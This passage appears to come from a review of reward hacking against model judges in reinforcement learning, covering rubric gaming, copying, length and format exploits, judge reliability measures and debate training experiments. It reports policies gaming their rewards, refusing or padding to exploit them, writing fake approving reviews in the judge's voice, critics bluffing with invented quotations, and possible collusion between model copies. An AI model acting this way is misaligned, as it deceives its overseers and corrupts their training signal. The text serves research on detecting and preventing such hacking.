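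Supplying a reference answer, as that judge's designers did, is the obvious way to reduce the judge's errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge without one is unsound from the start, because its verdict on an answer it has been shown does not track whether the answer is correct. In the worst case, such a judge accepts everything, so the gap between judged and true accuracy is 1 minus the true accuracy. A policy that is right 60% of the time can therefore appear up to 40 percentage points better than it is, and a weaker policy can be overrated by even more. References help only if the judge uses them, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that judges disregard a reference when it conflicts with what they already believe.

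Formatting can sway a judge as much as argument can. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental case. The researchers were training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on one set of factual questions with GPT-4o as judge, and testing it on another set, SimpleQA. Around step 400, judged accuracy on SimpleQA jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. That is about 6% of all responses, so the model was hardly more accurate than before. It had learned a style of headers, bullets, bold type and labels like "Key context:" that the judge accepted. Three other models and every other mix of rewards in the same project looked normal. One normal run with a judge is therefore poor evidence that the judge is safe, since the next model trained with it may start with different habits.

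Some designers now filter answers before the judge scores them. *MEMENTO* (2026), which describes a system that takes notes while reading long documents, reports frequent hacking of the judge in early experiments. The team began to screen each answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, partly with fixed rules and partly with a separate call to a model. An answer that fails loses its format credit. A second judge, which reasons before it scores, then checks the remaining answers for correctness. The team also evaluated the finished system with a different and much larger judge, so that tricks learned against the training judge would not inflate the results. However, the training and evaluation judges are both Qwen models and may well share some weaknesses.

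In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a program first tests each piece of submitted code. If the code passes, a model judge examines it for evidence of reward hacking. A submission that the judge classes as a successful hack earns no reward.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad question about quality with a list of narrow ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists rubrics among the remedies for "objective compression", which means reducing many aims to a single score. Rubrics make individual errors smaller, since a judge is less likely to be badly wrong about whether there are five artifacts than about whether an answer is good. But the judge can still err on each criterion, and the policy loses no reward for faults that no criterion covers.

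*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines how policies exploit hidden biases in the judge that applies the rubric. In realistic training, several biases act at once, which makes each hard to spot.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a small example of the second from story writing. On a measure of repeated phrases, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 11.51 and the model trained with ordinary rubric rewards scored 13.58. Some of the trained model's stories also had stray symbols and foreign fragments in the middle of sentences, which a human editor would have cut immediately. A model trained with both a curriculum of rubrics and pairwise comparisons scored 7.52. Because the experiment introduced the two changes together, it doesn't show how much each contributed, and pairwise scoring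 has its own failures.

The extreme case is a rubric that scores only surface features. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a policy trained on legal questions with a hand-written scoring function, rather than a judge model, that rewarded length, citations and a lawyerly manner. On 320 yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072 while the reward climbed steadily. Nearly all of the drop came from not answering. The share of responses with a usable answer fell from 0.900 to 0.109 because the long text left no room for the final line. The paper also proves that declining to answer is the best possible response to any surface-feature reward that doesn't penalize it.

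The reward is enough to explain the collapse, because it gave credit for words and no penalty for leaving out the answer. The researchers call the collapse strategic because accuracy rose from 0.556 to 0.657 on the questions the model did answer. But at an answer rate of 0.109, the model answered only about 35 questions, and a ten-point difference on so few is well within chance.

### Length and format penalties

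Judges and reward models tend to overrate long answers, so designers often penalize length, and sometimes this is clearly right. *ConTra* (2026) trains a model to write a short description to put before each passage in a document, so that a search system can find the passage more easily. Removing the length term from the reward lengthened the largest model's descriptions from 17.7 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 239.2 and lowered search quality from 0.8465 to 0.7084, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The length term mattered more overall than any other part of the reward.

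Padding can appear even when no model judges the answer. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), an exact program scores a set of items that the model commits to. When the right set had two items, the first version of the reward gave 1.0 for the exact set, 0.725 for the right two plus two useless extras, and 0.425 for one right item alone, ignoring a small penalty for each look-up. A model unsure of its answer therefore benefited from adding extras, and the trained models padded. The version used for the reported runs gives half of the reward for the exact set and subtracts for every surplus item. The same three answers then score 1.0, 0.325 and 0.30, so an unsure model gains almost nothing by padding. This fixed the problem by changing how a padded answer scored relative to its alternatives, and comparing those scores is a better guide than asking whether length is good or bad.

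In the 2024 study of direct preference training, correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

Models can also game format rewards. Designers add a small bonus reward for showing work or putting the answer in a box, so that a weak policy can earn something before it can get anything right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of such runs, reports that the format reward usually reaches its maximum while accuracy is zero. The run looks healthy because the total reward rises. The same account describes the opposite fault, in which a program marks 1/2 wrong because the expected answer was 0.5. Some apparent gaming is just bad answer extraction, and an investigator should rule that out first.

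### Copying, a way to win without persuading

Penalizing one kind of gaming can also lead a model to another. The clearest evidence comes from retrieval-based answering, where the model writes an answer from passages a system has fetched. A natural reward for this task is faithfulness, meaning how well the passages support each sentence of the answer. A sentence copied from a passage is fully supported even if it doesn't answer the question.

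*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that trained policies exploit this, and that the common defences only replace one shortcut with another. With a KL penalty, copying stayed at the starting model's level, but refusals more than doubled and the remaining answers became shorter and emptier. With a direct penalty on copying, the model declined most questions. The formula for the best policy suggests why the KL penalty has this effect. It penalises departures from the starting model's behaviour, so it does little to discourage bad habits the model already has, such as refusing.

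Copying sentences from the passages is reward hacking without manipulation. A copied sentence makes no claim about its own reliability, puts no pressure on the judge, and may even be true. It also conceals nothing, because the judge has the passages in front of it. The judge can be right that the passage supports the sentence and still reward the wrong thing, because support was only a proxy for a useful answer. A search for flattery, false assurances or confident language would find nothing here and might clear a policy that had learned little except to copy. Evaluators can catch the problem by measuring performance on the task itself and counting copied text and refusals.

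*Copying Is Not Grounding* also reports a reward that seems to block all these ways of gaming at once. It credits a sentence only if the policy did not copy it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. In the median setting, this reward cut the rate of unsupported statements by 38%, according to an independent judge, and the policy wrote 46% more supported sentences of its own. Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. But two judges comparing whole answers rated the policy's answers only on a par with the base model's. The older rewards had all risen in training too, and the same judges preferred none of those policies to the base model.

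### Several judges instead of one

How much adding judges helps depends on which errors they share. In the earlier example of the false assurance, correct answers score 0.80. If the designer averages the scores of three judges, the assurance gets 0.52 when it fools one judge and 0.73 when it fools two. Both averages are below the correct answer's score, so the assurance will never become the dominant answer in training. If it fools all three judges, it scores 0.95, as before.

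Sampling one judge repeatedly gives less protection against gaming. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses the average of eight verdicts from the same judge as each reward. Averaging reduces chance variation between verdicts, but it doesn't remove the effect of a phrase that reliably fools the judge, because that phrase will affect all eight.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports that the wrong answers one judge rewards, measured against what other judges reward, transfer to the policy's behaviour on new questions at a rate of 0.09. The rate is 0.26 when the comparison includes what all the judges share. So the errors a panel would cancel carry over less than the errors it would keep. The form of the answer and the type of question explain half to two thirds of the shared part. This suggests that a panel of similar language models helps less than simple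 averaging would imply, and that adding one quite different member, such as a program that checks citations, may help more than adding several models. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier findings that combining reward models, or scoring pessimistically when they disagree, does reduce overoptimisation. These findings are compatible, because disagreement is a useful warning only for errors that at least one member avoids.

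Test accuracy is an unreliable way to choose a checker to use as a reward. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four programs that check whether evidence supports a medical claim, using each as the reward for the same question-answering system. Whether the system could learn from a checker depended on how much the checker's verdicts varied during training, not on its accuracy on held-out examples. This makes sense under GRPO, because when a checker gives every answer in a group the same verdict, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the checker on that group, however accurate the verdict.

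### Retraining the judge and stopping early

Retraining the judge on fresh answers should keep it reliable as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit from their own curve. If a run covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

$$\gamma\, d \log k$$

Four stages add about $1.4\,\gamma d$ and sixteen add twice that, so each further stage adds less than the one before. The benefit applies only to the part of the problem that $\gamma$ measures and leaves ordinary noise in the grader unchanged. The calculation assumes that the constants are the same in every stage and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

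Retraining the judge also depends on correct labels for the new answers, which a gold model provides in that setting. If the labels come from the same model that is already being fooled, retraining will teach the new judge to be fooled as well. Someone assessing a claim that developers "refreshed" a judge during the run should ask where the new labels came from.

Early stopping takes fewer resources and needs no new judge, but the reward can't be used to decide when to stop. The legal policy's reward climbed steadily while its accuracy fell by 43 points. Scoring the policy at every checkpoint on a small set of questions with known answers would have revealed the fall.

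Where no such questions exist, a developer can test the judge's sensitivity instead. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma alter features such as format while holding the content fixed, and treat a resulting change in score as a sign of gaming. Compared with expert labels on 2,156 episodes from reinforcement learning environments, 78.4% of the cases they flagged were correct, and they caught 81.7% of the real cases. Because about one flag in five is false, a flag justifies a closer look at a run but is not enough to conclude that the policy is gaming its reward.

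In some runs, accuracy rises without a later decline. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a mathematics model with a judge whose stated confidence is meant to match how often it is right. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8% over the run without falling at any checkpoint, and from 44.8% to 51.7% on the hardest problems. A second policy, trained on the answer key, was statistically indistinguishable from the first on every group of problems, while random rewards produced no improvement. Training with an ordinary judge raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, but the direct comparison between the two judges was inconclusive, so calibration may not explain the larger gain. Training with a judge can evidently work as well as training on the correct answers, at least over one run and on problems where an answer key exists to confirm it.

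## Testing on problems with known answers, with and without an opponent

The cleanest way to test whether a policy learns to fool its judge is to train it on problems that have an answer key, but keep the key out of training and base the reward only on the judge's verdicts. A program separately compares the policy's final answers with the key. This comparison never affects the reward, so the policy cannot learn to game it.

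The investigator repeats the comparison throughout training, on questions the policy did not train on, and plots mean reward, accuracy and the reliability of the judge's verdicts. If reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the judge. The investigator plots reliability separately because a policy can get better at both the task and fooling the judge, and accuracy alone would not reveal the latter. A second training run, with rewards based on the answer key, shows how much the policy could have learned from perfect verdicts.

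### Measuring the judge's reliability

A common measure of reliability is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FN \times FP}{\sqrt{N_{\text{accepted}} \, N_{\text{rejected}} \, N_{\text{correct}} \, N_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

$TP$ is the number of correct answers the judge accepts and $FN$ the number it rejects. $FP$ is the number of wrong answers it accepts and $TN$ the number it rejects. The terms under the root are the total numbers of accepted, rejected, correct and wrong answers. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

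Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 650 of the correct answers and 90 of the wrong ones, so $TP$ is 650, $FN$ 50, $FP$ 90 and $TN$ 210. Dividing the numerator, 132,000, by the denominator, about 201,000, gives an MCC of about 0.66. The other two rows show the same judge's results if the policy, or a critic arguing against the policy, learns to fool it.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Mean reward | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
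|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 650 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 0.74 | 86% | 0.66 |
| Fooled by the policy | 690 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 0.93 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Fooled by a critic | 400 of 700 | 20 of 300 | 0.42 | 68% | 0.47 |

When the policy fools the judge, the mean reward rises from 0.74 to 0.93, but the policy is no more accurate. The share of right verdicts falls from 86% to 75%, only five points above what a judge would score by accepting everything. The MCC halves, and it also falls in the last row, where the judge has become too harsh.

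A simpler measure is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. It rises from 0.04 to 0.23 when the policy fools the judge. But wrong answers the judge accepts cancel out correct answers it rejects. If 700 answers were correct, a judge that accepted 600 of them and 100 wrong ones would have a gap of zero despite making 200 errors.

The MCC can mislead too, because it depends on how many answers are correct. If the policy improved until 900 of its 1,000 answers were correct, and the judge still accepted the same proportions of correct and wrong answers as early in training, the MCC would drop from 0.66 to 0.55 without any hacking. An investigator should therefore ask for the two acceptance rates as well.

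### A policy alone with its judge

Zhou ran a small version of this test on grade-school arithmetic problems. One model, Qwen3-4B, was both policy and judge. In each round it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without a reference answer. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of test answers, up from 72%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The acceptance rates in the paper imply that the judge's MCC fell from roughly 0.28 to 0.09.

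A control run shows that the judge's verdicts caused this. Zhou repeated the training with the answer key, instead of the judge, choosing the preferred answers, and kept everything else the same. The judge's overestimate barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three points.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, and were cleanly laid out, with bad arithmetic. The policy had not learned to write false assurances, and the judge was supposed to catch bad arithmetic, so "reward hacking" fits this case better than "manipulation". Other judges also accepted the same answers. A panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after it.

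Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low, at 20%, by telling the policy to return a bare answer without reasoning at length, so that there would be plenty of errors for the judge to miss. When the policy could reason, it started at 76% to 88% accuracy and the judge overrated it by only 9 to 13 points. Hacking did not always appear, even under conditions that favoured it. In a repeat with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed hacking and two did not, although they differed only in their random seed, which is another reason not to rely on one clean run.

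Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit itself. A judge that had instructions to recompute the answer and reject when unsure still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down an answer of its own before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. If the judge's own answer is truly independent, it accepts a wrong answer only when it happens to make the same mistake, so

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

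with accuracy measured on the problems the policy got wrong. This judge could solve 93% of the problems, which puts the ceiling at 7%. When Zhou used this kind of independent verdict as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

The formula also shows when the remedy fails. In a test on programming problems, Zhou selected the answer each judge rated highest out of 16. Committing first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's overestimate from 0.38 to 0.23. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the overestimate grew slightly, from 0.59 to 0.64. So the remedy works when the judge can do the task itself, which may not be true when a developer trains a new model on the verdicts of an older, weaker one.

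### Adding an opponent

Debate is meant for that situation. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models as well as question them. Two models argue before a judge, and any reward one gains, the other loses. A judge that can't solve a problem may still follow a specific objection to a solution, and if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, the training should favour true answers. But both debaters earn their reward by persuading the judge, so both have a reason to look for its weaknesses.

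Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report a significant improvement. Its debaters argued over reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and half the time the researchers assigned them the wrong one. This setup tests whether the judge picks the right side, but it can't show whether training makes a model answer better, because the debaters did not choose their answers.

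Other researchers have studied debate as a source of reward without training a model on that reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the labels a weaker judge gives after a debate with those it gives after *consultancy*, in which one model argues without an opponent, or after seeing only the answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a summary of this work, reports that debate beats consultancy only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. These comparisons test the judge before any model has been trained to win its approval, so they don't show whether debate's advantage survives training.

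### The DeepMind experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, is the fullest test of that question so far. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had been fine-tuned on examples but had not yet undergone reinforcement learning on this task. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers never updated. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition, and the researchers reserved half of them for testing. The judge solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy's accuracy was slightly lower at first but soon exceeded the judge's.

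The researchers compared four arrangements:

- In the single-player version, a solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct.
- In the two-turn debate, a critic reads the solution and argues against it before the judge decides.
- In the three-turn debate, the solver also gets to rebut the critic.
- In the verified version, a program compares the final answer with the key, and no judge takes part.

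If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both roles with different prompts, and each role could reason privately at any length before writing the text the judge saw. The researchers limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward for going over.

The researchers' post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* explains that after training they would discard the critic and the rebuttal and use only the solver's first answer. They therefore don't require the critic to be honest, as long as the solver trained against it learns to give correct answers.

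In the single-player runs, the reward kept rising, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and accuracy rose, peaked and then declined. In the debate runs, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on the test problems was 0.726 for the judge alone, 0.747 for debate and 0.773 for the verified reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between the judge alone and the verified reward, or (0.747 − 0.726)/(0.773 − 0.726).

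A two-point gain is small. The researchers put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. It also pools only three single-player runs and four debate runs, and there was only one verified run. The levelling off matters more, because the researchers used the answer key to locate each peak, and a developer without a key would not know when to stop. A single-player run that went on too long would end well below 0.726, while a debate run would end near its best.

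Slower training, rather than the opponent, might explain some of the difference between the debate and single-player runs. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes slow the solver's training, so hacking would set in later even if the critic had no effect. The three single-player runs differed only in their random seed, so none of them tests this. Slower training would not easily explain why debate's peak was higher, though, and there is some evidence that the debate runs had settled. Because the win rate can stay steady while both players are still changing, the researchers played each version of the solver against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, and each version of the critic against slightly earlier and later versions of the solver. The solver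 improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, and after that neither gained consistently on the other.

### A policy that speaks for the judge

The single-player policy began to write comments approving its own solution in the voice of the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. The policy also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and sometimes said the problem was flawed.

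One published transcript concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive during the day, in order. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The policy reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. But letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch. If $k$ of those seven letters are left, there are $k+1$ places for letter 9 and one more case in which it is already done. Adding $k+2$ over all 128 possible piles gives 704.

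After reaching 128, the policy wrote a step-by-step review in which the critic, called Bob in the prompts, finds no flaws, although no critic took part in that run. It also wrote an explanation as if from the judge and several remarks about how easy the argument was to follow. The judge accepted the answer, and its own explanation repeated the solver's argument almost step for step.

The prompts partly explain the form this took. The policy's prompts described an opponent named Bob who would look for errors and a judge who had to be convinced, and they required "exceptionally legible" reasoning to earn a reward. The policy's text echoes those phrases. A policy whose prompts didn't mention a judge or a critic might have found some other trick. The judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore persuasive language, but that evidently wasn't enough.

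Under the functional rule, the fake reviews are manipulation if removing them changes the judge's verdict. They are false and have no bearing on the mathematics. Their spread during training suggests that they increased reward, and the researchers associate them with high rewards for wrong answers. Deleting the reviews from a sample of transcripts and running the judge again would show whether the verdict changes. Late in training, counting fake reviews would not help find wrong answers, because nearly every output contained one, including the correct ones.

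The judge's behavior also changed, although its weights stayed fixed. As training went on, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it checked less. An investigator can monitor the length of the evaluations without extra work or an answer key.

Testing on new questions does not protect against this kind of hacking. With the verified reward, the policy scored much better on its training problems than on the test problems. When a judge gave the reward, training and test rewards stayed close together, and relatively close even after the researchers cut the training set to a fifth. Their explanation is that a flaw in the judge can be exploited on almost any question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. A policy may therefore learn to fool a judge on a few questions and then fool it on almost any other.

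### What the critics learned

With a critic present, the solver stopped impersonating the judge, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. At their best, the critics did what proponents of debate hope for. In one transcript, the solver had to minimise a product. It used the smallest value of a sum at which the derivative of a certain cubic has real roots. The critic pointed out in a few sentences that the cubic itself has only one real root at that value, while the problem needs three, so the supposed minimum is impossible. The judge checked the point and ruled against the solver.

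The critics often attacked solutions without a real objection. They picked at the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether a number had to be real. Early in training they frequently conceded that a solution was right, but by the end they rarely did. Training produced the same behaviour whether the prompt told the critic to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the solver. The reward favoured rejection in both cases.

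In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long text, and the critic could see the solution before deciding how to attack it. The collapse would be expected, because if the critic wins every time, the solver's answers all score close to zero, leaving little but noise to train on.

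Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, although at 150 words the critics used more bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that, with current models, debate training by default produces a critic that hacks the judge unless something restrains the players.

This bears on the disagreement over whether fixed judges are themselves the problem. The DeepMind team suspects that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They suggest debate as a safeguard, but the judge in a debate is also fixed, and the opponent optimises against it. In these runs, the opponent kept the solver from exploiting the judge, and a word limit kept the opponent from doing the same.

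### Weaker judges, hostile prompts and failed remedies

To test debate with a weaker judge, the researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to under fifty words. The single-player policy hacked this judge faster than the standard one. Two turns of debate preserved the judge's MCC better than no debate, and adding a third turn, a rebuttal, preserved it better still. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge supported almost the same accuracy as the standard judge did in a two-turn debate. In preliminary runs, the extra turn had not helped the standard judge.

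The text of these debates is less encouraging than the numbers. In the two-turn version, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed it. In the three-turn version, the solver answered in capital letters and made accusations of its own. Yet the judge's replies dealt more with the mathematics than in the two-turn version, perhaps because it had two conflicting accounts to check. This result does not fit easily with the threshold that Elasky and colleagues describe, below which debate is no better than consultancy, though the weakened judge may still have been above it.

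In another set of runs, the prompt told the solver to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first the solver obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in the solution. It learned to disregard the instruction during training because being right was an easier way to win than fooling the judge. Its accuracy rose to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs, with or without a critic. When the critic also had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors until the end of training and the judge's MCC was worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same.

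These runs show that the reward can outweigh a written instruction, but not that it would remove a tendency the model had acquired in earlier training. The researchers call the test mild. Debate also relies on both players trying to win. The researchers warn that if a model is already misaligned, two copies of it might share some other aim and cooperate to fool the judge.

Several simpler remedies did no good:

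- Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. If a policy gets a question right 70% of the time, two independent attempts are both right or both wrong 58% of the time, and then the judge can only choose on something other than the final answer.
- Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered the peak and led to a steeper decline. The researchers guess that the format took effort away from the mathematics.
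- Debates that allowed a draw, and debates against a ready-made critic that did not train, did no better than the single-player version.

The untrained critic's failure suggests, though not conclusively, that the critic has to learn along with the solver. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* itself cites an experiment that used best-of-n selection instead of training. In that experiment, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic improved it little further.

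The researchers also trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned reasonably quickly when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The critic could evidently tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble convincing the judge, either because the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the critic's arguments didn't change them. Either problem limits how much any critic can help this judge.

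### A similar experiment in which the critic won

Wells and co-authors described a closely related experiment in a 2026 research update, which the DeepMind paper discusses as concurrent work. They too trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, and they compared this setup with a single-player version and with training on a verified reward. The solver's accuracy rose in every setup, and with the weaker judge it rose more under debate than without an opponent. But in the four-turn debate, the judge became much less reliable after about fifty training steps because it began rejecting correct solutions.

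The critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms, usually by saying it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. Some agreed with the solver in their first turn, then denounced the solution in their last, when the solver could no longer reply.

| | DeepMind | Wells and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | Below its potential on hard problems | Already strong on the chosen problems, but with little room to reason |
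| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model as the policy |
| Last word | Critic in two turns, solver in three | Critic in two turns and in four |
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Mostly held | Fell as it rejected correct solutions |

The word limit is the most likely reason for the difference in the judges' reliability. When the DeepMind critics had no limit, they too overwhelmed the judge. Letting the critic speak last probably also makes the judge less reliable, since an agreement followed by a denunciation works only if nobody can answer it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's two-turn debate and the judge remained reliable. The judge's ability matters as well. With the stronger Qwen judge, Wells and co-authors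 saw the same decline, but slower and less severe.

The more puzzling difference is that the solver in this experiment kept improving while the judge was failing, whereas DeepMind's solver collapsed when the critics had no word limit. One possible reason is that the judge still favored correct solutions despite the critic's attacks. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, its MCC is only about 0.19, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be rewarded, so training should still push the solver toward correct solutions. Errors caused by the solver's own wording are more dangerous, because the solver can increase its reward by using more of that wording. A falling MCC therefore does not always mean that the policy is getting worse. An investigator has to find out which player is causing the errors and whether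 the judge is rejecting correct solutions or accepting wrong ones.

The starting point may have helped too, because the policy of Wells and co-authors was already good at these problems. The DeepMind researchers believe this is why the experiment restricted the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the improvement could then have come from learning to fit solutions within that limit, which needs much less guidance from a judge than learning new mathematics does. The results also come from a single random seed, and the runs lasted about a hundred steps, so a later collapse is possible.

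Both experiments rewarded the critic for every rejection and gave it no incentive to be honest. Experimenters could penalise critiques that the solver shows to be spurious, or have both sides make their final statements at the same time, but neither change would necessarily be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on a related game in which one model argues and another estimates how likely the first model's claims are to be true. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

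### What mathematics cannot show

Competition problems suit debate partly because errors in a proof are objective, a critic can point to one in fifty words, and a judge can check it using only the text it is given. The judge of the museum answers could not verify from the answer a critic's claim that one of the five artifacts was invented. A critic could make the same claim about a real artifact just as briefly and confidently. The DeepMind researchers expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones where no objective answer exists. Bluffs that the judge rejected in mathematics might succeed there.

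In another way, these problems may have made debate look worse than it is. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the right number. Even when the critic found a real flaw, the judge often had to solve the problem itself to know whether the flaw mattered, which a weak judge can't do. If the task were to judge the reasoning, finding the flaw would be enough.

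Accuracy on final answers also doesn't show how the policy reached them, or whether it would mislead a judge on questions without an answer key. The judge and the policy in the DeepMind study came from the same model family, so the results may not carry over to a human judge or a very different kind of judge. For tasks without clear answers, the DeepMind team proposes training with small models and replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that isn't used in training. As with any gold model, the resulting curves would not show errors that both judges share.

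## When selecting for persuasiveness helps the judge and when it misleads

In the mathematics experiments, researchers rewarded a solver for convincing the judge in the hope of getting correct solutions. A developer can also select models only for persuasiveness, whichever side they argue, and this does not necessarily make the judge's verdicts worse.

Debate rests on the hope that true answers are easier to defend than false ones. If they are, making both debaters more skilful should help the true side more, because its facts hold up under scrutiny. The false side has to omit, distort or invent evidence, and its opponent has an incentive to point this out. A developer could then select the most persuasive debaters using only the judge's approval, without knowing the correct answers, and the judge would become more accurate.

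Everything depends on which side gains more from the selection. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Let $E_C$ be a model's rating when it defends correct answers and $E_I$ its rating when it defends incorrect ones. In a debate between two copies of the model, the judge then picks the correct answer with probability

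$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_I - E_C)/400}}$$

If the Elo rating for arguing the correct answer, $E_C$, is 200 points higher than the rating for arguing the incorrect answer, $E_I$, the judge should choose the correct answer 76% of the time. Raising both ratings by the same amount doesn't change this probability, so selecting for persuasiveness helps the judge only if it raises $E_C$ more than $E_I$.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

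Khan and colleagues ran their test with older models, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, using hard questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Over three rounds, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. In consultancy, a single model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. Both formats had a 900-word limit.

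To make a model more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-n sampling. The model wrote several versions of each argument, 16 in the main comparison, and GPT-4-Turbo chose the one most likely to convince a judge. Like the judge, GPT-4-Turbo could not see the story.

| What the judge receives | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
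| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between 20 debaters of varying strength. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they argued for the correct answer, and the judge was more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater faced each other. This also held when the judge was a different model from the one that chose the arguments. But the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers but argue badly for wrong ones, sometimes even conceding, so selection has more room to improve arguments for wrong answers.

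A simpler reason follows from the arithmetic of consultancy. Let $w_C$ be the share of cases a consultant wins when it has the correct answer, $w_I$ the share it wins with the wrong one, and $W$ the average of the two. The judge is right when it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{w_C + (1 - w_I)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + w_C - W \;\le\; \frac{3}{2} - W$$

If a consultant wins 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy cannot exceed 60%, and if the consultant always wins, the judge is right only half the time. Debate has no such limit, because when two copies of a model debate, one wins whenever the other loses, so $W$ stays at one half. In consultancy, accuracy must therefore fall at very high win rates, even if the consultant uses no special tricks. The limit also depends on assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A model that chose its own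 answers and was right 90% of the time could win every case and leave the judge 90% accurate.
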